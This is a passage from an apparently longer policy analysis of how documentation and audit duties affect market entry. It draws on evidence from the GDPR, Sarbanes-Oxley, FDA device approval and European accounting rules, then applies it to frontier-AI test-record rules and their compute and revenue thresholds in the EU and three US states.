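Regulation has reduced entry in some industries, but the largest measured effects come from rules that also limited what firms could do or made them wait for permission to sell. Rules that mainly require documents have had smaller or less certain effects. The evidence that compulsory audits deter small entrants is somewhat stronger.

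### Apps after the GDPR

The most alarming figures come from mobile apps. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect on May 25, 2018. It restricted how developers could use personal data and added paperwork, such as updating each app's privacy policy. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter then fell by 47%.

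The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of total usage. The apps that never appeared probably mattered more. Each new group's share of usage fell by 45%, almost as much as entry, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. If they could, a new cost would have deterred only the apps that hardly anyone would have used, and the total usage of new apps would have fallen much less than their number. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

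It isn't clear how much of this the GDPR caused. Researchers can't easily compare apps under the law with similar apps outside it, because the law covers any app that processes EU residents' personal data, and developers elsewhere seem to have reacted too. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of those from developers in six non-EU countries. Either the law affected apps worldwide or something else was removing them everywhere.

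Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the number of apps in Google's store fell because of a clean-up by Google rather than the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to be compatible with newer versions of Android, and it then removed apps whose developers hadn't updated them in time. This was the first clean-up on such a scale in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store saw no similar drop.

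This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. Janßen and colleagues reply that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. They also note that the apps that left had received few updates, but Google's clean-up would explain that at least as well as the GDPR would.

Google's policies are a less likely explanation for the fall in new apps, because entry also halved in Apple's store, where those policies didn't apply. The decline began before May 2018, which could mean that developers were planning ahead or that the app market was slowing down anyway.

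The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. 85% listed administrative burdens among the difficulties of compliance. The survey missed developers who had quit and apps that nobody started building. It still suggests that the GDPR reduced entry, though perhaps by much less than half.

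### How customers and investors reacted

A rule can also hurt small firms by leading customers to choose larger suppliers. Websites rely on outside technology vendors to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites during 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the leading ones, so market concentration (the extent to which a few vendors dominate) rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

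The drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Vendor use there was still 6% lower and concentration 6% higher.

The recovery doesn't prove that the law had only a brief effect. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so without the GDPR they might have used even more by December. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have realised that they could ignore the law. The initial drop is better evidence of the law's effect, since three-quarters of it happened within a two-day window around the deadline.

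Johnson and colleagues' results are consistent with websites preferring large vendors because they expected better compliance from them. A small vendor could therefore lose business even if its own compliance cost nothing. Johnson and colleagues didn't measure how many new vendors entered.

Investors also reacted to the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the number of venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. They attributed any fall in EU deals relative to the United States to the GDPR. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, the GDPR reduced the number of EU deals per month by 26%, and by 30% for ventures up to three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months.

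This method can exaggerate the damage if investors move their money from Europe to the United States. Suppose each had 100 deals a month and investors moved ten of Europe's to the United States. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but its 90 deals would be about 18% fewer than America's 110. The researchers found similar effects when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, which makes this less worrying, although some money could have moved to those countries as well.

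A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separates investors by where they are based. It finds that European deals led by US investors fell by 21%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Joint deals between EU and US investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because US investors joined deals led by European investors.

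A later revision of the same study (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. In the data-dependent industries, it found a 19% relative fall in European funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. A general slump in Europe can't easily explain that. The most likely explanation is that distant investors found it harder to judge whether a startup complied with an unfamiliar law, so they stayed out or relied on a local partner. The studies count deals rather than new firms, but a startup that can't raise money often doesn't last long.

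### What it costs to document financial controls

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act is closer to a record-keeping duty. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies including Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires public companies to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor attest to the assessment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) describes the task as formally documenting, testing and reporting on the controls.

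A company may require two managers to approve every payment above $10,000. It would write this rule down, check a sample of payments for both approvals and keep the evidence for its auditor. A developer documenting its safety tests would do similar work.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured the rule's effects by comparing US companies just above and just below a size limit. Companies could delay complying if their public float, the value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. Companies close to the limit should otherwise be alike, so differences between the two groups probably come from the rule. Iliev found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, but also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

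That result comes from the rule's early years, when it was unusually expensive. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Congress's auditor, cites a study of companies that lost their exemption from the outside audit of controls between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year they lost it. For 2019 to 2023, GAO's own small sample shows a median rise of 13%, or $219,000. By then, regulators had dropped some audit procedures as unnecessary, in 2007, and companies and auditors had presumably learned what was good enough. Fees levelled off after the first year but didn't fall back, so most of the increase was a continuing cost.

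GAO also reports survey figures showing that companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million internally in 2023, while those with more than $10 billion spent around $1.8 million. At these averages, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend at least 0.1% of it, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.009%. The survey wasn't representative, but the smaller share at larger companies is consistent with a mostly fixed cost.

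These figures are reported spending rather than forecasts, so they are also a useful check on the earlier estimate that test records cost a developer between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. The controls cover a whole company's finances, often across several offices, which is probably more work than documenting the tests of a few models. A test-record duty that cost much more than $2 million a year would therefore be surprising.

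In a 2013 survey that GAO examined, auditors' fees made up almost half of the Section 404 costs of companies required to have the audit. Adding an audit can therefore nearly double what a company pays to comply.

### Do documentation costs keep companies off the stock market?

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studied three size limits for US listed companies, set at a public float of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies below each limit could follow lighter rules on disclosure or audits. More companies than expected were just below each limit while it was in force, and the excess disappeared in years when it was not.

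The researchers used this clustering to estimate what the rules cost. A company can lower its public float by replacing shares with debt, but too much debt is expensive. A company that would otherwise have a float of $76 million can get below $75 million cheaply, while one at $150 million would have to distort its finances badly. For some company between them, avoiding the rules costs exactly as much as obeying them. The researchers estimated what that company's float would have been without the rules, then used earlier research on the cost of excess debt to calculate the cost of the rules.

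In the published version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that each set of rules costs companies near the limits 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. They estimate a total cost of 4.3% for the median listed company, but this figure is less certain because it depends on assumptions about how costs change with company size. Other assumptions give estimates from 2.1% to 6.3%.

The 2022 version also estimates how these costs affect the decision to go public, using data on 21,066 venture-backed companies. After 2000, an average of 0.95% of them went public each year. Without Sarbanes-Oxley, the figure would have been only slightly higher, at 0.96%, because many candidates were small enough to be exempt. Without any of the regulatory costs in the study, it would have been 1.4%.

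Ewens and colleagues emphasise that this explains only 7.4% of the fall in stock-market listings since before 2000. But a rise from 0.95% to 1.4% would still increase listings by almost half, so the rules may have deterred about a third of the companies that would otherwise have listed.

Going public is also different from entering a market. A software company that stays private can sell the same software to the same customers, so a cost that discourages going public doesn't necessarily stop anyone from starting a business.

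Lighter rules don't always help small companies either. In 2012, Congress temporarily exempted newly listed companies from several requirements. GAO says the effect on the number of listings is unclear. It also cites a study in which investors paid less for shares of eligible companies than for those of similar companies that had listed earlier. Investors want a discount when they know less about a company, so a newcomer that saves money on documentation may pay more to raise capital.

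### Waiting for a regulator's approval

In medical devices, delay seems to matter more than paperwork. A 2017 study by Ariel Dora Stern of Harvard Business School found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 34% longer to approve the first high-risk device of its kind than to approve later ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Stern estimated that the delay cost $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market. Unlisted companies with less than $500 million in revenue made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones.

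The delay may not be why small companies avoided new kinds of device. They may have lacked money for clinical trials or a sales force to persuade doctors. An extra cost of 7% seems too small to halve their share on its own, unless they were very short of cash.

Stern attributes the delay to uncertainty about the regulatory process, not to the novelty of the products, according to a Smith School of Business article on the research. A pioneer has to find out what evidence the regulator wants, and the next company can follow its example.

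*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) offers a better comparison, because the FDA loosened its rules for only some types of device. Companies produced more and better new technology in those types than in the rest, and the gains were largest among small and inexperienced firms. This is good evidence that approval costs hold back newcomers. But a duty to keep test records, unlike an approval rule, doesn't stop a release.

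Testing requirements make entry slower and more expensive, but they can still benefit customers by helping them learn which products are good. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares medical devices in the EU with those in the United States, where the requirements are stricter. In the study's model, the US rules are close to optimal, and the EU would benefit from more testing.

### Mid-sized firms pay the largest share

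If all compliance costs were fixed, their share of a firm's spending would fall steadily as the firm grew. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic tested this for US regulation as a whole in their working paper *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They used data on occupations and tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work, and put the average at 1.34% to 3.33% for 2002 to 2014.

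Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, the later journal version, finds that the share of wages spent on compliance peaks at firms with around 500 employees rather than falling steadily with size. These firms spend a 47% larger share than the smallest firms and an 18% larger share than the largest. If a firm with 500 employees spends 3% of its wages on compliance, the smallest firms spend about 2% and the largest about 2.5%.

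The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists the researchers' three explanations: fixed costs, rules that vary with a firm's size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs explain why the share is lower for large firms than for mid-sized ones. Exemptions and lax enforcement can keep it low for the smallest firms.

The measure probably misses part of the burden on small firms because it leaves out work done by outside lawyers and accountants. A Cato Institute research brief cites surveys in which outside advisers make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a ten-person firm is more likely than a bank to hire a lawyer by the hour. The data also can't include firms that were never started because the rules looked too expensive.

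The percentages are a poor guide to frontier AI, where chips can cost more than staff. The overall pattern is more relevant, because a developer that has just outgrown its exemptions may face the full rules without an incumbent's revenue to spread the cost over.

### The closest match: rules on company accounts

The study that comes closest to a pure documentation duty is about ordinary company accounts. European countries require firms above certain sizes to publish financial statements, and some of them to have the statements audited. In *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, Breuer compares industries where the rules covered more or fewer firms to see how the rules affected competition. Coverage varies because the same size limit covers many firms in an industry of large companies and few in an industry of small ones.

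*How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (Breuer, 2021) found that reporting duties increased competition, while audit duties only imposed a fixed cost that deterred smaller entrants. Breuer later discovered errors in the program code and published a correction (Breuer, 2025). The correction reports weaker evidence that reporting duties increase competition and mixed evidence on whether they help or hinder entry. It still finds that audits are a barrier to entry.

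This study is the best match because a duty to publish accounts doesn't restrict a firm's products or how it makes them, and because the study separates the effect of writing documents from the effect of auditing them. Section 404, by contrast, combines documentation with testing and, for larger companies, an audit. Firms also need accounts for taxes and for their banks, so the duty mostly adds to work they already do, much as a careful AI developer already logs its tests.

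Accounting rules may be more favorable to entrants than a new duty to keep test records would be. Outsiders can learn from published accounts which markets are profitable, and this may attract entrants. Test records that only a regulator sees can't have that effect. Accounting also has established standards and many trained accountants, whereas few people have experience documenting safety tests of frontier models.

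*Uneven Regulation and Economic Reallocation* (Breuer and Breuer, 2022) finds less employment and production in European industries that are directly subject to more financial-reporting regulation. Some of the lost activity may have moved to countries with lighter rules. AI developers have less to gain from moving, because the EU's rules would still cover the models they sold in the EU.

### What carries over to frontier AI

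Most of these rules required much more than keeping records.

| Rule | What it required besides records | Firms affected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A legal basis, often consent, for using personal data, and limits on its use | Businesses of every size, including one-person app developers |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | Tests of financial controls, with an outside audit for larger companies | Companies with publicly traded shares |
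| US approval of high-risk medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, and permission to sell | Device makers, large and small |
| European accounting rules | Publication of accounts, with an audit for some firms | Ordinary companies above a size limit |

The app study probably tells us the least about frontier AI, because many apps cost little to make and earn almost nothing. A $1,000 legal bill would be enough to stop a hypothetical hobbyist from launching an app that they expect to earn $500, and thousands of developers may have been in roughly this position in 2018. An organisation about to spend $140 million on a training run is in a different position. The same bill would add 25% to the cost of a hypothetical $4,000 app, but compliance would have to cost $35 million to add 25% to the cost of the training run. That is far more than any plausible estimate for test records.

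The GDPR also reduced what apps could earn. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. By contrast, an AI developer that keeps test records can still sell the same model to the same customers.

One finding about apps does apply, however. Developers were poor at predicting which apps would succeed, so when they launched fewer apps, the number of successes fell almost in proportion. If success in frontier AI is similarly hard to predict, a small extra cost could deter a firm that would have become a leading developer. Losing that firm would matter much more than losing one app among millions, because the market has only a handful of firms.

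The evidence on web vendors applies only partly to AI developers. A website could be fined for sharing visitors' data unlawfully, so it had a reason to choose vendors that seemed safe. A bank that uses a frontier model isn't fined for gaps in the developer's records, though it might still trust a large developer's paperwork more than a small one's.

The investment studies are more relevant because AI startups depend heavily on outside investors. An American fund that doesn't understand what the EU expects in a Model Report might avoid a European developer or wait for a local partner. This is less likely to stop a frontier developer than a small startup, because someone investing $1 billion can afford a few weeks of legal advice that might cost too much for someone investing $500,000.

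Stern's findings suggest that uncertainty could hurt incumbents more than entrants. In AI, the existing developers are the pioneers, so they have to find out what regulators will accept. Entrants can then copy what those developers publish, such as the frontier frameworks that California requires. Europe's duty is more detailed, but it gives entrants less to learn from because they can't copy an unpublished Model Report.

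Audits are the part of these rules most likely to deter entrants, judging by Breuer's results and the Sarbanes-Oxley costs. But Illinois requires audits only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the median rise in audit fees that GAO found, $219,000, would be about 0.04% of that. The first AI audits will probably cost much more because auditors have no established method to follow. Even at ten times the GAO figure, though, an audit would cost less than 0.5% of revenue.

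## Which developers are exempt, and do the exemptions protect startups and research organisations?

The three US state laws protect startups well, because a frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue has almost no duty to keep test records. In the European Union, a startup that trains a systemic-risk model has nearly the same duties as Google. Protection for research organisations is less certain. New York exempts universities but California doesn't, and a large donation might make a non-profit a "large" developer even though an investment of the same size wouldn't.

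### Which models count

In all three states, a model meets the compute threshold if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster explain that New York's total includes the original training run and any later modifications. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses 3 × 10^25 to modify it therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

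Levi and colleagues say that New York's law covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs. This threshold probably comes from the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature replaced in March 2026, since Morrison Foerster's account of the amended definition doesn't include it. A startup therefore shouldn't rely on the threshold for an exemption.

Only a handful of models are above the US threshold so far, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

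The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, but it only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that contests its status should keep full records while it waits.

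The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results, number of users and access to tools. The three states' laws do not cover models below 10^26 operations, however capable they are.

Regulators mostly have to trust developers' own figures for computation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups warn that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

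### Which developers get relief

The states' second test is whether a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a startup can raise $3 billion, hire 300 people and still be exempt from most of the duties.

The EU has no revenue threshold, but its Code of Practice gives some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to slightly larger "small mid-caps". Under a recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these firms should have simplified ways to comply, where proportionate, and may be exempted from some reporting commitments. For test records, the main relief is that the Code allows small firms with limited capacity to provide a less detailed Model Report.

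Under the EU's standard definition, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A startup with 100 employees, no sales and €2 billion in the bank therefore qualifies, though it could hardly claim that it can't afford to describe its tests properly. The relief is more useful to poorly funded groups, but few of them train systemic-risk models.

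The EU also exempts some open-source developers from writing technical documentation for the authorities. Their models must have a free licence and public weights, and can't be systemic-risk models, so the exemption doesn't help frontier developers.

The most important EU exemption for researchers is in the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in Open Future, 2025). A university can therefore train a model and study it internally without these duties. But offering a model for download can count as placing it on the market, so a university that publishes the weights may lose the exemption.

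New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. California has no such exemption. Crowell & Moring describe Illinois's act as covering anyone who trains a frontier model, which would include a university that trains one.

For now, a lack of chips protects most academic groups in the United States better than any exemption does. A university with 1,000 of the chips used in the earlier cost example would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. It would need only about ten months for 10^25, so the EU's lower threshold could affect a university much sooner.

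### Six developers

Suppose six developers each release a model in every jurisdiction after all the rules have taken effect. Five trained their own models, using 2 × 10^26 operations each, and the sixth fine-tuned another company's model that was trained with the same number of operations.

In the table, "basic" means the developer only has to keep, for five years, what it redacts from a transparency report with no test results. "Full" means it also has to keep what it redacts from its framework and test summaries. In Illinois, "full" also includes the unredacted audit report. "EU records" are the Model Report and a detailed description of the evaluations, which a signatory of the Code keeps for at least ten years.

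| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $3 billion in funding and no revenue | Basic | Basic | Basic | EU records |
| Non-profit laboratory with a budget of $100 million | Basic | Basic | Basic | EU records, perhaps in less detail |
| University consortium | Basic, or full if its members' revenue counts | None, if the exemption covers it | Basic, or full if its members' revenue counts | None for internal research; EU records if it puts the model on the market |
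| Company that fine-tunes someone else's model | None | None | None | None, unless the fine-tuning is very large |
| Subsidiary with $5 million in revenue and a parent with $50 billion | Full | Full | Full | EU records |
| Startup with revenue of $620 million last year | Full | Full | Full | EU records |

If the funded startup stays out of Europe, it can legally delete all of its test transcripts the day after release. If it also releases the model in Europe, the American exemptions help it much less, because it has to document its tests for the EU's AI Office anyway. It still avoids the summaries, fees and audits in state law.

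Non-profit laboratories get no special treatment. Their status could even put them at a disadvantage, because the state laws refer to "annual gross revenues" and non-profits normally record donations as revenue. A laboratory that received a $600 million donation could arguably become a large developer the following year, while a startup that raised $600 million by selling shares would not. A legislature could fix this by excluding donations or by counting investment as well.

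**The university consortium** has to work out who the developer is. A private university with a hospital can easily have more than $500 million in revenue, so in California it could count as a large frontier developer even if it sells no AI. If a separate organisation trains the model and no single university controls it, the members' revenue probably doesn't count. But that organisation may not be an accredited university, so it might not qualify for New York's exemption. The legislature there exempted Empire AI by name, which suggests that consortia aren't covered automatically.

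**The fine-tuning company** is outside California's law because a company counts as a frontier developer there only if it uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. New York and Illinois based their laws on California's, so the result is probably the same there. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, that is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

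Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fallback threshold for a company that modifies a model but can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission's guidelines set the fallback at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 would take on a provider's duties only because the original developer kept its figure secret. The Commission could avoid this by publishing a rough range for the training compute of each large model.

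**The subsidiary** is a large developer because the laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes for Illinois. This stops a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its AI work into a small one. The subsidiary can usually reuse its parent's framework and lawyers, so the full duties burden it less than they would an independent firm of the same size.

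**The growing startup** has little time to adapt. If its revenue for the year passes $500 million in October 2028, it still counts as small until December 31 and counts as large from January 1, 2029. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois's audit duty begins 90 days after a developer first qualifies, which would be April 1, 2029. The startup should therefore begin keeping good records in 2028, before any state requires it to. The EU has no threshold at $500 million, but a company of this size will normally have lost its small-firm status there years earlier.

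### What happens as computing gets cheaper

As computation gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers developers with smaller budgets. If the price of computation halves every two years, then in four years a run of 10^26 operations would cost $35 million instead of the $140 million estimated earlier, and a run of 10^25 would cost $3.5 million instead of $14 million. Documentation costing $2 million would add almost 6% to the cost of the larger run and 57% to that of the smaller one.

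In the United States, the revenue threshold would still exempt most of these developers. The EU has no such threshold, so the problem is more serious there.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter raised this problem when they published it in July 2025. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could be above 10^25 operations within a few years. The estimates count models, not providers, but even if 200 models came from only 20 companies, that would be more companies than the drafters planned for, and some of the models would be far behind the frontier. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a threshold set at the frontier will be 1/64 of the frontier level three years later.

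The drafters suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give developers a fast and reliable way to contest their status, use measures other than computation, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models.

The Commission can make the first change without reopening the act, which requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to help their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

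LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal list included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority than before. By April, the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions about the threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. These answers help developers understand the rule but don't exempt any of them.

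One advantage of the delay is that developers know the threshold when they plan a training run. The Commission could keep most of that certainty by resetting the threshold every January, for example at a tenth of the largest known run. Bommasani and colleagues' California report recommends that legislators plan from the start to update thresholds, and to replace the measure if it stops working. California's law partly does this by having the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

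### Do firms avoid growing past a threshold?

An exemption can discourage growth if firms lose it when they become larger. The best-known evidence comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees face extra labour rules, such as a duty to set up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. It estimates that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

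In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied patents around the same limit. Firms just below it were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products grew, probably because a successful invention would push them over the limit. Their model suggests that the rules reduced innovation in France by more than 5%. An earlier version of the study found that the loss was in incremental improvements, not radical inventions.

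The $500 million revenue threshold should have a much smaller effect. Suppose that crossing it costs a developer $5 million a year, which is a high estimate, and that each extra dollar of sales brings in 50 cents of profit. Giving up $10 million of sales would then cost the developer as much as complying. Only a company that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $510 million has a reason to stay below the threshold.

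Few fast-growing companies will ever report annual revenue in that range. The chance is about 3% for a company whose revenue doubles every year and about 21% for one whose revenue grows by 10% a year. A company in this range could move a few contracts from December to January, which would delay its duties by a year without much effect on its business. Firms can't outgrow the cost of the French rules as easily, because much of it rises with the number of workers.

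Developers are more likely to stop just below the compute threshold, since they choose the size of a training run in advance. A European startup planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut it by 10% and avoid the presumption, along with the evaluations and the Model Report. The smaller model would be only slightly less capable and about as dangerous, but there would be fewer records of its safety tests. The Commission's power to designate smaller models makes this less attractive, if the Commission uses it.

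### Ways to make the duties lighter

Legislators can also reduce the cost of the duties for every developer they cover, most simply by accepting documents that developers already write. New York lets a developer use its system card or model card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, as its transparency report if the card contains the required items. This avoids duplicate work, but it improves the records only if the list of required items is good.

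Standard forms would probably help entrants more. The EU's existing form for a model's general documentation has no section for safety tests. In the earlier example, the new developer spent 12 person-months on legal analysis and its framework. If a good template halved that, the developer would save $150,000, or about 14% of its first-year bill. An incumbent that has already written its own documents would save almost nothing. Developers might fill in the form and stop thinking about risks it leaves out, so it should have room for other results.

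The EU Code also lets developers wait to compile some of their records until the AI Office asks for them. This saves the most work when requests are rare, but they may not be rare for frontier developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

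Shared evaluators could reduce the cost of testing as well as record-keeping. Suppose building a good set of simulated networks for hacking tests costs $1 million and testing one model on it costs $50,000. A developer working alone would pay $1.05 million, but ten developers sharing the networks would pay $150,000 each. A shared evaluator could also store the records in one format, which would make the results easier to compare.

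The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). California is planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support safety testing, but the legislature has to fund it first. A public evaluator would help entrants most if it tested their models for free. It would need enough staff to test them promptly, because a few weeks of delay can cost an entrant more than keeping the records does.

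The states can also accept federal compliance in place of compliance with their own rules. As Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains, a state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as compliant as long as it follows that standard.

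In California and New York, this option covers only the reporting of safety incidents, so it does little to reduce the work of documenting tests. Illinois's version also covers frameworks and audits, and could spare a developer from paying for two audits a year. Congress hasn't yet passed a comprehensive law that could replace the state duties. States could help sooner by accepting the test sections of an EU Model Report, which many large developers already have to write. Developers would still have to publish a version of those sections, because the AI Office's copy isn't public.

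### Dangerous models from small developers

The main objection to the exemptions is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. If the startup with $3 billion and the company with $620 million in sales release equally capable models, a criminal can misuse either one. But the states require test summaries from only the second, and their fines apply only to large developers. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by counting spending on AI as well as revenue, although a startup with no sales would still be exempt from its audits.

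Compute thresholds miss some capable models too. Bommasani and colleagues listed R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the notable frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards with very little computation, and the company that does the fine-tuning normally has no duty to record what the altered model can do.

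A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53, summarised in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would have required new legislation. That would have protected small developers from a sudden change in the rules, but the legislature might have taken a year or more to respond to a dangerous model.

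A better compromise would be to exempt small frontier developers from writing summaries and hiring auditors, but not from keeping their test logs. Testing software already saves the logs, and storing them is cheap, although keeping them secure costs more. Investigators could then examine the logs after an incident, and an entrant would need very few extra staff. The law would also need to require a few basic tests, because a developer that ran none would have no logs to keep. For models below the compute threshold, regulators would need the power to designate a model based on its capabilities, as the Commission can.

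## What has happened to frontier developers since the first laws took effect?

So far, there is no clear case of a developer leaving a market, postponing a model or paying a fine because it had to document its tests. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. At least one startup has released its first large model since then, though it probably used too little computation for the main duties to apply. But the period is short, and several bigger changes affected the industry at the same time.

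### Who was above the thresholds

The best starting point for measuring entry is a list by Epoch AI that stops in mid-2025, just before the EU duties began. It contains 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and the Chinese startup now called Z.ai. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that threshold.

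Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10^25. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three models above the threshold, from companies including OpenAI and xAI. The counts can differ because many developers don't publish their figures. Epoch AI's estimates of computation from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, could easily have been above the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't say exactly which companies California's law covered on its first day.

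One of the 12 had already dropped out. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, before any of these duties applied.

Microsoft wasn't among the 12, but in June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) described its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. This is a form of market entry, but it is weak evidence about barriers to entry, because no plausible documentation cost would deter Microsoft.

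### A startup that documented its tests anyway

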